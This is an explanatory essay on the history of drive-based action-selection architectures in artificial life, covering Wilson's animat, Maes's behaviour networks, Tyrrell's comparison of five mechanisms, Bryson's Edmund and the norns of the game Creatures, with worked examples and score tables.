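# Drive-based and emotion-based architectures in robotics and artificial life: their rise, their decline, and their bearing on AI alignment

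## The first animats: Wilson's learning animal and Maes's competing motives

In 1985 Stewart Wilson, an American machine learning researcher, described a simulated animal whose only task was to find food, with no instructions for doing so. He called it an animat, short for artificial animal, and the word soon came to cover any simulated or robotic creature that must meet its own needs in an environment. In *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal*, Wilson (1986) argued that animals surviving in real environments exhibit the essence of intelligence, so even a crude simulated animal should be instructive, provided that its problems resemble an animal's problems of survival.

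Wilson defines an animal as a creature that lives among many sensory signals, only a few of which matter at any moment. Its actions change these signals. Some signals, such as those that come with eating or with the absence of pain, have a special status, and the animal acts to get them at roughly the best rate it can. Needs enter the definition only through these special signals. The animat has no body chemistry that makes food good for it, so food matters only because its signal has special status.

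### A grid of trees and food

The animat lives on a grid whose cells hold a tree, a piece of food or nothing. According to Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, it senses only the contents of the eight cells around it and can step into any that is clear. It has no map and no memory.

Its behaviour comes from a population of condition-action rules, a scheme that Wilson took from the computer scientist John Holland and simplified. The senses deliver a string of binary digits. For worlds of this kind, *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) uses two digits for each neighbouring cell (11 for food, 10 for a tree, 00 for a blank), so the view is 16 digits long. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain wildcards, which match either digit. Its action is one of the eight moves. A rule with many wildcards can therefore express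 something like "if there is food to the north, go north, whatever else is around".

At each step the program finds all the rules whose conditions match the current view, which usually propose different moves. Each rule has a numerical strength, and the program chooses among the proposed moves at random, with better odds for those proposed by stronger rules. All the matching rules that proposed the chosen move then give part of their strength to the rules that produced the previous move. If the chosen move lands on food, the rules that proposed it receive the reward. Over many trials these transfers carry credit backwards from the food, so a rule that only brings the animat within reach of food also grows strong.

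The program breeds new rules by recombining the conditions of two parents. It picks the first parent from the whole population, favouring stronger rules, and the second from the rules with the same action. One operator puts a wildcard wherever the parents differ, which tends to make the offspring more general. The program can also create a rule to fit the current view when the existing rules are inadequate.

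Wilson noticed that this scheme rewarded reaching food but contained, in his words, "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers" (Holland's term for rules). A rule that led to food by a roundabout route could do as well as one that led straight there. So Wilson gave each rule an estimate of the number of steps left to the food, and divided the rule's strength by that estimate when choosing a move. A rule with strength 60 and an estimate of three steps would score 20, while a rule with strength 50 and an estimate of two steps would score 25 and be more likely to be chosen.

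Wilson judged the animat by how fast its performance improved and how far its rules generalised, and Bull reports that it found effective paths to food. Wilson's simpler 1994 design, ZCS, shows more clearly how close such a creature can come to the shortest path. ZCS dropped the distance estimate and discounted rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Wilson used a factor of 0.71, which makes a reward two steps further off worth about half as much. Cliff and Ross rebuilt ZCS with 400 rules and ran it for 10,000 trials, each beginning at a random blank cell and ending at food. In a small world where the eight neighbouring cells always give enough information to choose the right move, the average number of steps to food fell very quickly to near the optimum.

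In a larger world, the animat again performed near the optimum, but it could not learn the best path from every cell because some cells looked identical to it. In open spaces it was often surrounded by blank cells, and the food may lie in a different direction from each such place. Cliff and Ross also built a maze with two cells that look the same but require opposite moves. One bit of memory was enough for the animat to learn to tell them apart.

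Wilson's animat also never gets hungrier, an omission that matters more for the history of drives. It has a need, in the sense that food is rewarding, but it has no drive, meaning an internal variable that rises as the need goes unmet and pushes behaviour harder. It has to learn how to get food, but because it has no other need, it never has to choose between food and water.

### The animat path to AI

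Wilson made the case for the wider programme in "The Animat Path to AI", which appeared in *From Animals to Animats*, edited by Meyer and Wilson. He started from Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one could build an intelligent machine either by beginning with an abstract skill such as chess or by giving it the best sense organs that money could buy and teaching it like a child. Wilson wrote that artificial intelligence researchers had followed the chess route and had given the child machine little attention in forty years.

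Wilson objected that programs built to imitate one human skill, such as chess, leave out the sensory environment that real creatures always live in and their needs, which are satisfied to varying degrees. Such programs also emphasise search and exact reasoning over perception, categorisation and adaptation. In his view, this makes it hard to connect a program's symbols with physical stimuli, and the program tends to fail completely when the task differs even slightly from the one its author had in mind. He also argued that if two programs play chess equally well by different means, scientists have no way to tell from the exercise which is the better account of intelligence.

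The alternative was to start with a whole animal, however simple, and keep it whole while making its world harder. This requires a measure of difficulty, since otherwise a researcher can always pick a world that suits the animal. Wilson proposed that the field classify environments by difficulty, offered a first classification, and asked for a theory of how efficiently an animat copes. The structure of an environment can matter more than its size, because in some worlds what the animat currently senses is enough to determine the right move, and in others, such as Cliff and Ross's maze, it is not.

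Wilson's argument holds up fairly well as a criticism of the artificial intelligence of 1990, but as a route to intelligence it relies on an assumption he could not yet defend: that what works in an easy world will still work, with additions, in a harder one. Cliff and Ross found some evidence against this even in Wilson's own kind of design. When they lengthened the chain of moves needed to reach food, the learned rules became less stable and performance could collapse suddenly. They partly blamed rules that were too general and led to bad moves in some of the places they covered.

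Two contributors to the same volume had other doubts. Brendan McGonigle, a psychologist at Edinburgh, thought that studying simple reactive animals offered few clues about how a system grows from weak to strong. David McFarland, an Oxford zoologist, argued that there should be no general-purpose robots because there are no general-purpose animals. He thought a designer should first ask what niche the robot will occupy, such as laying bricks or disposing of bombs. If McFarland was right, improving an animat makes it a better specialist and may not bring it closer to general intelligence.

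The programme has continued on a small scale. Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, evolved simulated robots, some with soft bodies, that had to feed themselves and reproduce. At best, they sustained nearly half of their population without outside support. The robots and their worlds are far more complex than Wilson's animal and its grid, but the tasks are still eating and reproducing, which suggests that the programme's early steps are harder than they looked in 1990.

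### Maes's network of behaviours

Pattie Maes, who worked at the Free University of Brussels and at MIT, studied a problem that Wilson's animat never faced, which researchers call action selection. A creature usually has some motivation towards several behaviours at once, such as feeding, drinking and sleeping, but only one or a few can control its muscles. In a stable world, a designer can settle the choice in advance with a fixed routine. Maes was interested in creatures with many jobs to do in a world where the chances to do them come and go. She borrowed McFarland's example of a domestic hen, which will sometimes eat an egg it is given and sometimes brood on the same egg, depending on the hen's internal state.

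Earlier designs mostly handled such conflicts with a hierarchy, in which higher units decide which lower units may act. Maes wanted no unit in charge. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) describes a design in which the choice of action emerges from behaviours that excite and inhibit one another. Maes aimed to keep the speed of a reactive system while allowing some of the foresight of a planner.

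Each behaviour in the network has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, a list of the conditions it brings about or removes, and a number called its activation. *Maes*, an entry in an online survey of agent architectures, compares this format to the operators of STRIPS, an early planning program. The lists determine the links between behaviours. Walking to water is linked to drinking if it makes drinking possible, and it conflicts with eating if it takes the animal away from its food.

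Activation enters the network from two sides. The current situation feeds every behaviour whose conditions it meets, and the motivations feed the behaviours that would satisfy them. In the planning exercises of *Maes Nets*, a set of course notes, a user sets the goals; in an artificial animal, hunger and thirst do that job. Activation then moves along the links in three ways:

- A behaviour that cannot yet run sends activation back to behaviours that could supply its missing conditions.
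- A behaviour that can run sends some forward to the behaviours it would make possible.
- A behaviour drains activation from any other that would destroy a condition it needs and currently has.

In simplified form, the activation of behaviour *i* at time *t* is

$$a_i(t) = k(t)\,\bigl[a_i(t-1) + s_i + m_i + b_i + f_i - h_i\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the input from the situation, *m* the input from motivations, *b* the activation passed backwards from blocked behaviours, *f* the activation passed forwards from executable ones, and *h* the amount lost to inhibition. The factor *k* rescales every behaviour's activation to keep the total constant; without it, activation would grow without limit. The full rule also divides each flow among the behaviours that compete for it. The strongest executable behaviour that has reached a threshold runs, and its activation then drops to zero. If no behaviour qualifies,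 the threshold falls by a tenth and the network repeats the cycle.

In an example with invented numbers, an animal is standing at some food and can see water in the distance. It is slightly hungry and very thirsty, and it can eat, drink or walk to water. Each condition that holds contributes 20 units of activation, hunger contributes 10 and thirst 70. A blocked behaviour passes back an amount equal to its whole activation, while forward and inhibiting flows are each a quarter of the sender's activation. Total activation is 120 and the threshold starts at 40.

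| Behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Drink | 70 | 57 | 88 |
| Walk to water | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Result | Nothing runs | Animal walks | Animal drinks |

In round 1 drinking is far ahead, but the animal is not at the water, so it cannot drink. Eating is possible but falls short of the threshold, which then drops to 36. In round 2 the blocked drinking behaviour sends its 70 units back to walking. Eating subtracts 7.5 from walking, because walking would take the animal away from its food. Walking's total is 102.5 before rescaling and 40 after, which is above the threshold. By round 3 the animal has reached the water, the threshold is back at 40, and the animal can drink.

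Thirst influences the appetitive behaviour (the search that creates a chance to drink) only through the consummatory one (the drinking itself), and nobody has written a plan to walk first and then drink. The same network can also produce opportunistic behaviour. If hunger is raised to 30 and thirst lowered to 50, eating starts with 50 units, so the animal eats the food in front of it before seeking water. Maes reported that the simulated creatures showed this kind of opportunism, along with fatigue, selective attention and displacement behaviour, the apparently irrelevant acts that animals sometimes perform when their motives conflict.

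How much of this is emergent is debatable. The sequence of behaviours is emergent, but the designer still has to specify what each behaviour requires and changes, and choose the threshold and the relative weights of situation, motivation and inhibition. If the situation has too much weight, the creature drifts from one opportunity to the next, and it may walk past food if its motivations have too much. Resembling an animal's behaviour is also a weaker test than keeping an animal alive, and the network did poorly against the alternatives in Toby Tyrrell's later comparison.

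### Paris, September 1990

Maes presented the animal version of the network at the first conference on Simulation of Adaptive Behavior, held in Paris from 24 to 28 September 1990. Wilson chaired it with Jean-Arcady Meyer of the École Normale Supérieure. In their preface, Meyer and Wilson described the meeting as a test of two hypotheses. The modest one was that people who study animal behaviour and people who build autonomous robots could learn from each other. The bolder one was that they already shared a new field, the study of adaptive behaviour in animals and machines.

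They concluded that the conference strongly supported both, though they were judging an event they had organised. The conference received more than 90 papers, and the volume has 62. The programme committee included McFarland, the psychologist Frederick Toates, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time). Participants disagreed about a good deal, including whether to simulate animats or build them and whether control should be hierarchical or flat. But Meyer and Wilson were struck that biologists and engineers were thinking about similar problems.

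One session was on motivation and emotion. It included papers by the physiologist Michel Cabanac, on pleasure as the means of resolving conflicting motives, and by Jürgen Schmidhuber, on building curiosity and boredom into neural networks.

Meyer and Agnès Guillot opened the volume with a review of 172 works and a definition of adaptive behaviour that gave the field a common vocabulary. Following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, they gave every animat a few essential variables that must stay within certain ranges for it to survive or operate successfully. These ranges define a viability zone, and behaviour is adaptive when it keeps the animat inside that zone. By this definition, a hungry rat and a robot with a low battery are in the same position. Homeostasis, which keeps internal variables within an acceptable range, is one way to stay in the zone.

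Meyer and Guillot also wanted future research to provide more than proofs of principle and ad hoc solutions to particular problems. Most early animats were tested in worlds designed by the same researchers who built them, so there was little basis for ranking one mechanism above another. In Paris, Tyrrell and John Mayhew, of the University of Sheffield, presented a simulated environment for experiments on behavioural choice, complex enough to make the choices difficult.

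## Tyrrell's simulated animal: five ways to choose an action, compared

The environment that Tyrrell and Mayhew presented in Paris became the test bed for Tyrrell's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*. Tyrrell (1993) put five mechanisms for choosing actions into the same simulated animal and counted how often each version mated before it died. He thought theories of animal choice had multiplied for decades because researchers had little more than thought experiments to test them with. Earlier simulated worlds, including Wilson's grid of trees and food, were too simple for this, because their animals usually had two or three internal variables and could do little except move about.

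### A life of at most ten days

Tyrrell's animal is a small male omnivore on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. A day lasts 500 timesteps, a third of them dark, and old age kills any animal by its tenth day. At each step the animal performs one of 35 actions. It can walk, run or look in any of eight directions, eat one of three kinds of food, drink, clean itself, rest, freeze, look around, sleep, court or mate.

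Thirteen problems compete for these actions. The animal has to eat, drink, groom, keep its temperature steady, avoid getting lost, and be back in its den by nightfall to sleep. It has to watch for predators, flee from them, and stay near cover. It also has to mate, and to keep away from cliffs, large animals that might trample it, and the edge of the world. It can see at most three squares away, often inaccurately, and at night it sees only its own square.

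A single number between 1 and 0 represents health, and the animal dies at 0. The various dangers reduce health in different ways. If the water level *w* falls below 0.25, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{0.25-w}{0.25}\right)^2$$

so a level of 0.20 costs only 0.04 of the animal's health, but a level of 0.05 costs 0.64. Dirt can never cost more than 0.5, so it cannot kill a healthy animal by itself. A predator can kill one outright.

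The score is the number of times the animal mates in its lifetime, which serves as a proxy for the number of genes it passes on. To mate, the animal has to find a female, court her and then copulate, and only about half of the females are receptive. A longer life helps only by giving the animal more chances to mate. Tyrrell left out offspring, relatives and rivals because including them would have meant assuming how other animals of the same kind behave, which is close to assuming the answer.

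He also measured how much time each problem requires. Sleep requires 33% of the animal's time, dealing with predators 30%, water 15% and food 10%. The smaller problems bring the total for survival to 109%, and the animal does best if it spends about another 14% on mating. So whatever mechanism chooses its actions, the animal must neglect something or find actions that serve two needs at once.

### Drives and reservoirs

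The simplest of the five mechanisms comes from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory. Each need has a drive strength. The program considers only the need with the highest strength, a rule known as winner-take-all, and picks the action that best serves it. When thirst is strongest, the animal drinks if there is water in its square, walks to any water it can see or remember, and otherwise explores.

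Tyrrell first computed the drive to drink from the water deficit alone. The animal walked straight past good food and water, and it dithered. Dithering is easy to picture with an equally hungry and thirsty animal standing between a bush and a pool. It eats a little, which leaves thirst as the larger need, so it walks to the pool, drinks a little, and walks back to the bush. Most of its time goes on walking. Tyrrell's remedy was to make the drive depend on opportunity too:

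$$\text{drive to drink} = 0.95\,(d + d \times s)$$

Here *d* is the water deficit and *s* is the strength of the best water source the animal can see or remember. At a pool where *s* is 0.9, a deficit of 0.4 gives a drive of 0.72. If the same formula governs hunger, a food deficit of 0.5 with no food around gives only 0.48, so the animal keeps drinking. Adding *d* and *s* would make an animal drink when it was not thirsty, while multiplying them would leave an animal dying of thirst with no drive to search for water it could not yet see.

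Once Tyrrell had adjusted the numbers, grooming and other low-priority activities did win this kind of contest in his tests, though McFarland had suggested they might never do so.

The second mechanism is a model by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who pictured motivation as water collecting in a tank. An internal need opens a tap that fills the tank, and an external stimulus acts like a weight pulling on the outlet valve. The water pressure and the weight together determine how strongly the animal tends towards the behaviour, and performing it drains the tank. Lorenz wanted to explain, among other things, why a cat that has long had nothing to hunt will eventually stalk prey that isn't there.

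Tyrrell gave each need its own reservoir, again with winner-take-all between them. The food reservoir rose at every step by 2.2 times the food deficit. In the first version, mating reservoirs grew so large that the animal ignored predators. A single bite also emptied the food reservoir, so the animal wandered off without eating more. Tyrrell then capped the reservoirs, had each bite remove a fixed 30 units, and froze the levels overnight.

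But the reservoirs still drifted away from the animal's real deficits, because in Lorenz's design the deficit controls how fast a reservoir fills, not how full it is. Suppose two animals start with empty food reservoirs and a deficit of 0.1, and neither eats until its deficit reaches 0.3. One walks quietly and takes 200 steps to get there. The other runs often, uses up its food faster and takes 100. The average deficit is 0.2 in both cases, so the first reservoir now holds 2.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 88 units and the second holds 44, which gives the first animal twice the tendency to eat even though both are equally hungry.

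Draining the tank also causes errors, because a bite of fruit and a bite of cereal both remove 30 units, though the fruit can supply nearly three times as much fat. Tyrrell could find rates that worked for a while, but they stopped working as the animal discovered better feeding places, or when he moved it to a world where food was elsewhere. He concluded that the decision should depend only on the present deficit and what the animal can do about it, not on how long a need has gone unmet. The design's one attraction was that its animals were the most single-minded and finished what they started.

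### Two networks and a hierarchy

The ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Gerard Baerends had proposed hierarchies in which a general system such as feeding controls more specific behaviours. Neither had specified a design precisely enough to program, so Tyrrell built a generic version. It applies winner-take-all at every level, choosing first among needs, then among ways of meeting the chosen need, and finally among actions. The first choice is critical because a mistake there rules out every action that would have served another need. Choosing well at the top level also requires nearly all the information that the lower levels use. For example, a ripe fruit in the animal's square matters to the choice between feeding and drinking as well as to the choice between eating and exploring.

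Maes's network, which has no top level, did very badly in this comparison. Tyrrell traced the failure to the rule that a need reaches appetitive behaviours, such as approaching water, only through consummatory ones, such as drinking. While the animal cannot yet drink, these two behaviours pass activation to each other, and both grow stronger. Eating food already in the animal's square gets no such boost, so an animal standing on cereal would often set off for distant water even when it was about as hungry as it was thirsty.

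Tyrrell tried four versions of the network and many parameter settings, but none fixed the problem. One difficulty was how to add up activation arriving from several behaviours. Three ways of eating all pass activation to approaching food, but they serve a single need, so the network should not count it three times. Exploring receives activation from behaviours that serve the separate needs for food, water and mating, so all of it should count. The network cannot distinguish the two cases, so any fixed rule gets one of them wrong.

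The mechanism that did best began as a controller for robots. The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton arranged behaviours in a hierarchy but let every branch stay active. Each node passes positive or negative numbers, called preferences, to the nodes below it. The controller selects an action only when the preferences reach the individual actions, and it selects the one with the highest total. Tyrrell called this a free-flow hierarchy.

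His first version scored zero. Moving serves almost every need, so the eight walking actions received so many preferences that the animal hardly ever stopped to eat or mate. Tyrrell made two changes and called the result the extended Rosenblatt and Payton mechanism. He subtracted penalties from appetitive behaviours, since a walk to remembered water takes time and a predator may interrupt it. He also gave most weight to the largest preference instead of simply adding them all together, because adding can count the same need several times. For example, hunger can favour a step west because the animal sees food there, remembers food there, and might find some by exploring.

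Keeping every branch active helps when one need rules out an action and another favors one. In Tyrrell's example, a hazard lies to the north of the animal and food lies to the west. The numbers below are invented.

| Move | Preference from hazard avoidance | Preference from hunger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| East | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| South | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

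Suppose the hazard has an urgency of 0.95 and hunger has an urgency of 0.8. Under winner-take-all, the hazard gets full control, and the animal steps south, directly away from it but no nearer to the food. The free-flow hierarchy sends the animal west, which brings it closer to the food and is nearly as safe, since avoiding the hazard only requires not going north. The table sums the preferences for simplicity. Tyrrell's rule gives a lower figure for west, but west still wins.

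### The scores

Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the world, the original and three variants. The first variant altered the animal's perception, the second made its navigation worse, and the third changed how often actions failed, how much energy they used and how conspicuous they made the animal. The table gives the average number of matings in a lifetime.

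| Mechanism | Standard world | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Tyrrell warned against reading too much into small differences. He compared the simulated world to a canary in a coal mine, whose collapse is a good reason to look for gas but does not prove there is any. He counted a low score against a mechanism only if he could trace it to a central feature of the design that would also cause trouble elsewhere. The cases against Lorenz's and Maes's mechanisms meet that standard fairly well. The gap in scores between drives and the rigid hierarchy means little, particularly because Tyrrell used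 the drive formulas for the hierarchy's top level.

The winner's lead is real within this simulated world, but it is uneven across the variants. More than half of its advantage over drives comes from the third variant. In the first, it beat the rigid hierarchy by only 0.13, about the difference chance would produce.

The way Tyrrell tuned the mechanisms is another reason to be cautious about the results. He tried to set the parameters with genetic algorithms, which breed better settings over many generations, but had to give up. Some mechanisms had several hundred parameters, and the best value of each depended on the others. Results also varied greatly by luck, so a mechanism that averaged six matings might get none in one life and fifteen in the next. He therefore tuned all five by hand, spending roughly equal time on each. The rigid hierarchy kept the lower-level weights of the free-flow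 one, which may not have suited it. As Tyrrell acknowledged, Maes had specified her network so fully that he had less room to interpret it favourably, whereas Rosenblatt and Payton had left open the rule for combining preferences, so he could look for a good one.

From the failures he drew up 14 requirements for any mechanism of this kind:

- It should handle every type of problem, including those that involve no deficit, and it should not favour a behaviour because of how many needs or signals feed into it.
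- The tendency to act on a homeostatic need should be proportional to the current deficit.
- It should prefer consummatory actions to appetitive ones, both within a need and between needs.
- It should persist with an action and complete sequences, yet break off in an emergency and take rare opportunities.
- Its sensors should report amounts and not just presence or absence, and it should allow different rules for combining signals.
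- It should avoid winner-take-all between needs, combine their preferences, and be able to choose compromise actions.

The extended mechanism met all of these requirements, though Tyrrell had some doubt that it was persistent enough. This is weak support for the mechanism, because he derived the list from the same tests and then developed the mechanism with those faults in mind. The last line of the list is also the most open to dispute, because the drive model fails all three requirements in that line and still came second.

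### Edmund, which attends to one need at a time

Joanna Bryson, then at MIT, challenged that last line in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. She thought that an animal in a dangerous world might do better by ignoring much of what it could sense. She tested the idea in Tyrrell's environment with Edmund, an architecture she had developed with McGonigle, the Edinburgh psychologist who had doubted the value of studying simple reactive animals. She used Tyrrell's own code for the rival architecture and reproduced his results.

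Edmund works from a ranked list of drives, each with a condition that triggers it. In Bryson's usage, a drive is an entry on this list and doesn't have to grow stronger as a need goes unmet. Fleeing comes first and mating second, well ahead of eating. At every step, the program goes down the list from the top and performs one action for the first drive whose condition holds. After acting on some drives, such as looking around for predators, it skips them for several steps so that it can act on lower ones.

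Each drive has a short plan, which is also a ranked list. The plan for mating is to copulate if there is a courted female in the square, to court if there is an uncourted one, and otherwise to go after a female. While the animal follows this plan, hunger doesn't affect what it does, but a predator does, because the program checks for predators first at every step.

Bryson started with an animal that only pursued mates. It lived for less than half a day on average, but it scored just over 2.0, about eight times the average for Maes's network. She then added other behaviours, watched the animal and fixed what went wrong. Cats killed it when it froze, so she stopped it from freezing near cats. It fell off cliffs while chasing females, so she made it take account of cliffs when choosing a direction. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 trials and kept the best set, which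 improved the score by 25%. The programming took about six days in all.

She also ran both mechanisms in worlds with much less food. These worlds had, for instance, between 5 and 35 fruit sources instead of between 50 and 81.

| World | Edmund | Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Edmund, scarce food | Extended Rosenblatt and Payton, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
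| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund won in three worlds and lost clearly in the third variant. Over Tyrrell's four worlds combined, Bryson found no significant difference between the two. That is still a problem for Tyrrell's list, because Edmund almost never combines the preferences of different needs. Bryson had removed Edmund's one case of compromise, in how it used food and other resources, while trying to improve its score in the third variant.

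Their scores differed much more when food was scarce. In the standard world, the older mechanism lost about 40% of its score and Edmund about 10%. The most likely explanation is that Tyrrell had balanced his weights for a world with plenty of food, and that a ranked list depends less on such a balance. The experiment cannot confirm this because nobody retuned the older mechanism for scarce food. In the second variant, Edmund's score rose when food became scarce, which Bryson does not explain.

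Bryson argued mainly that Edmund takes less effort to design. It has 26 thresholds, whereas the free-flow hierarchy has 264 weights, and she judged it to be about ten times simpler to design. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because 189 of the weights are simply 1 or −1, which leaves 75 that someone had to choose with care, and because they omit the design decisions made in ranking Edmund's behaviours. Still, having fewer parameters let Bryson search six thresholds automatically, while Tyrrell's attempt to search hundreds of parameters had failed. She concluded that finding a good design is the bottleneck for both programmers and natural selection, and that ignoring information makes the search easier. Her examples of animals that ignore information include a digger wasp, which treats caterpillars as food only when it is in the relevant phase of its behaviour.

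Bryson's comparison shares the weaknesses of Tyrrell's, because she tuned her own architecture, Edmund, by hand in a single simulated world. She also had an advantage over Tyrrell, since she knew the published score she had to beat. When Edmund lost in the third variant, she read the simulator's code to find out why and revised the animal. It still lost, so the extra knowledge did not change the outcome in that case.

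None of the six mechanisms learns how to choose. Tyrrell excluded learning partly because an animal that began with no knowledge would probably die the first time it experimented with a predator or a cliff. His world also has about 10<sup>100</sup> distinguishable states, far too many to explore in ten days. The animal could remember where it had found food or water, but its designer had to decide in advance how it would respond to everything it might meet.

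## Creatures: a computer game whose animals learn by reducing drives

In *Creatures*, a computer game from 1996, players hatch small furry animals called norns, teach them a few words, keep them alive and breed them. Each norn has a set of drives, such as hunger, fear and loneliness, and learns to choose actions based on how they change those drives.

Steve Grand, a self-taught British programmer, started the game in 1992 as a nine-month project, but he later recalled that it took about five years. According to Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998), Grand asked Dave Cliff, the artificial life researcher who had rebuilt Wilson's ZCS with Ross, to evaluate the result, and Cliff was impressed enough to join as a consultant. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra described the design in the paper *Creatures* (1996), shortly before the game went on sale.

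### A brain of about a thousand neurons

Norns live in a world about 15 screens wide and four high, with food, toys, lifts and hostile animals called grendels. The player appears as a hand that can move objects, stroke a norn to reward it or slap it to punish it. A norn can also learn commands made of a verb and an object, such as "push toy".

Each creature's brain has about 1,000 simulated neurons, arranged in nine groups called lobes, and roughly 5,000 connections between neurons. A home computer of the time could run about ten such brains before the game slowed down badly.

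A norn first chooses an object and then an action. Each class of object has a neuron in the attention lobe. These neurons compete, and the norn looks at the object whose neuron wins. The decision lobe has 16 neurons, one for each possible action, such as approaching the object or walking west. Alan Zucconi, who reconstructed the brain for a documentary about the game, found that the first norns used only 12 of them. The effect of the "push" action depends on the object, so a norn pushes food to eat it and pushes a lift to go up.

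The largest lobe sits between the senses and the decision lobe, and its 640 neurons stand for situations. Each neuron has one to four inputs and fires only when all of them are active. One might combine "hungry", "looking at food" and "it is near me". There are about 128 possible inputs, which gives some 11 million combinations of up to four, so the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of them. It keeps the combinations that reward or punishment repeatedly reinforces, because reinforcement strengthens their connections. Without reinforcement, a connection weakens, detaches and reconnects to another input.

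Connections from these situation neurons either encourage or discourage each action. A decision neuron adds up the encouragement, subtracts the discouragement and accumulates the result over a short period. The creature then performs the action with the highest total.

In Tyrrell's terms, this is winner-take-all between actions, with no earlier contest between needs. Hunger and boredom can both favour the same action, as in the free-flow hierarchy that did best in his tests. But the brain has two weaknesses by his standards: it counts a need more than once when several active neurons include it, and it chooses one object before it compares actions. In Zucconi's reconstruction, attention depends on what the norn sees and hears and on the nouns the player types, so hunger can make a norn eat the food it is looking at but does not make it look for food.

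### Reward as a chemical reaction

A norn's body contains up to 256 simulated chemicals. Each is just a number with a concentration, and its only properties are the reactions that the norn's genes define. Some reactions form a simple metabolism, in which starch becomes glucose and glucose supplies energy. Others imitate poisons and an immune response, which Grand and colleagues included mainly because the public would expect them in an animal.

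Each drive is also a chemical, and the higher its concentration, the more pressing the drive. Zucconi lists 13:

- pain, hunger, coldness, hotness, tiredness and sleepiness
- loneliness, overcrowdedness, fear, anger and sex drive
- boredom and a closely related need for pleasure

Fear and anger work the same way as hunger. In Salon's interview *The emotional machine* (2002), Grand called this the simplest possible way to build emotions. He thought the difficult part was recognising when to be afraid.

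Events in the world do not change the drives directly. They release other chemicals, called drive raisers and drive reducers, which react as follows:

$$\text{drive raiser} \rightarrow \text{drive} + \text{punishment}$$

$$\text{drive reducer} + \text{drive} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The second reaction happens only if some of the drive is present, so a hunger reducer produces no reward in a norn that isn't hungry. The first reaction doesn't need the drive to be present. Most actions also have side effects. In an example from Grand and colleagues, a shower relieves heat, cold and tiredness but makes the norn sleepier.

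Suppose that a meal releases 40 units of hunger reducer and 10 units of a chemical that raises sleepiness. If the chemicals react one for one and the norn's hunger before the meal is *h*, the net reward is

$$\min(h, 40) - 10$$

| Hunger before the meal | Reward | Punishment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

These numbers are invented, and in the game the reactions happen gradually, but the same meal is still a good experience for a hungry norn and a slightly bad one for a full norn. In Wilson's grid world, by contrast, food always brought the same reward. Researchers later developed a mathematical version of the idea that reward is the reduction of a drive.

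The norn still has to connect the reward to what it did. When a situation neuron is active and the action it feeds is under way, the connection between them becomes sensitive to reward and punishment, and this sensitivity then fades. Reward strengthens the sensitive connections that encourage the action, while punishment strengthens those that discourage it.

A norn might have two situation neurons, one for "food is near" and one for "food is near and I am hungry". When the norn eats while hungry, both are active and both become more encouraging of eating. When it eats while full, only the first is active, and it becomes more discouraging. After enough meals, the second neuron strongly favours eating, while the first has had a mixture of reward and punishment. According to Grand and colleagues, the norn can learn such distinctions as long as neurons for specific situations fire more strongly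 than neurons for general ones.

Each connection also has a short-term strength, which reacts sharply to a single event, and a long-term strength, which slowly follows the short-term one like a moving average. As a result, a norn that has one bad experience will avoid repeating the action for a while, but not permanently. A norn can also apply what it has learned to new objects, because an unfamiliar object activates the neurons for the features it shares with familiar ones.

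A norn's eating when hungry is poor evidence that the learning rule works, because the behavior is partly innate. Zucconi counted 19 instincts in the first norns. Each is a gene that supplies reward or punishment for a particular action in a particular situation, and the brain processes these instincts while the norn sleeps. Eleven reward obedience to the player's words, two encourage courtship and mating, and the other six include instincts to rest when tired and eat when hungry. Without them, the player would have had to reward or punish almost everything a young norn did.

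About 320 genes specify all this, including the brain's lobes, the chemical reactions and the points where chemicals act on the brain. Norns inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, with occasional mutations and duplications. Since genes define the chemical reactions, breeding can in principle change how a norn's drives work as well as how it looks.

### Sales as results

Grand and colleagues said that they had built a product and had few scientific results to offer, writing that "sales figures will be our results". The norns behaved in varied ways, seemed to learn and rarely got stuck repeating themselves. Some appeared to cooperate in playing with a ball, or chased a norn that showed no interest in them. The designers could not tell how much of this social behaviour was genuine and how much observers were reading into it.

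By that measure the game did well. *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem* (Cliff and Grand, 1999) dates its release to late 1996 in Europe and mid-1997 in the United States and Japan. In October 1998 Times Higher Education put sales at 600,000 copies. These sales are good evidence that people enjoyed keeping norns, but weak evidence that the drives were the reason. Tyrrell had compared rival mechanisms in the same animal, but there was no version of *Creatures* with the same furry animals and a simpler brain, so nobody knows how much the learning rule contributed to sales.

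Grand had also encouraged the confusion his report warned about. He told Salon that he deliberately made it easy for players to see norns as people and care about them, because this was the point of the game. His mother once cried when the program crashed during a love chase between two norns.

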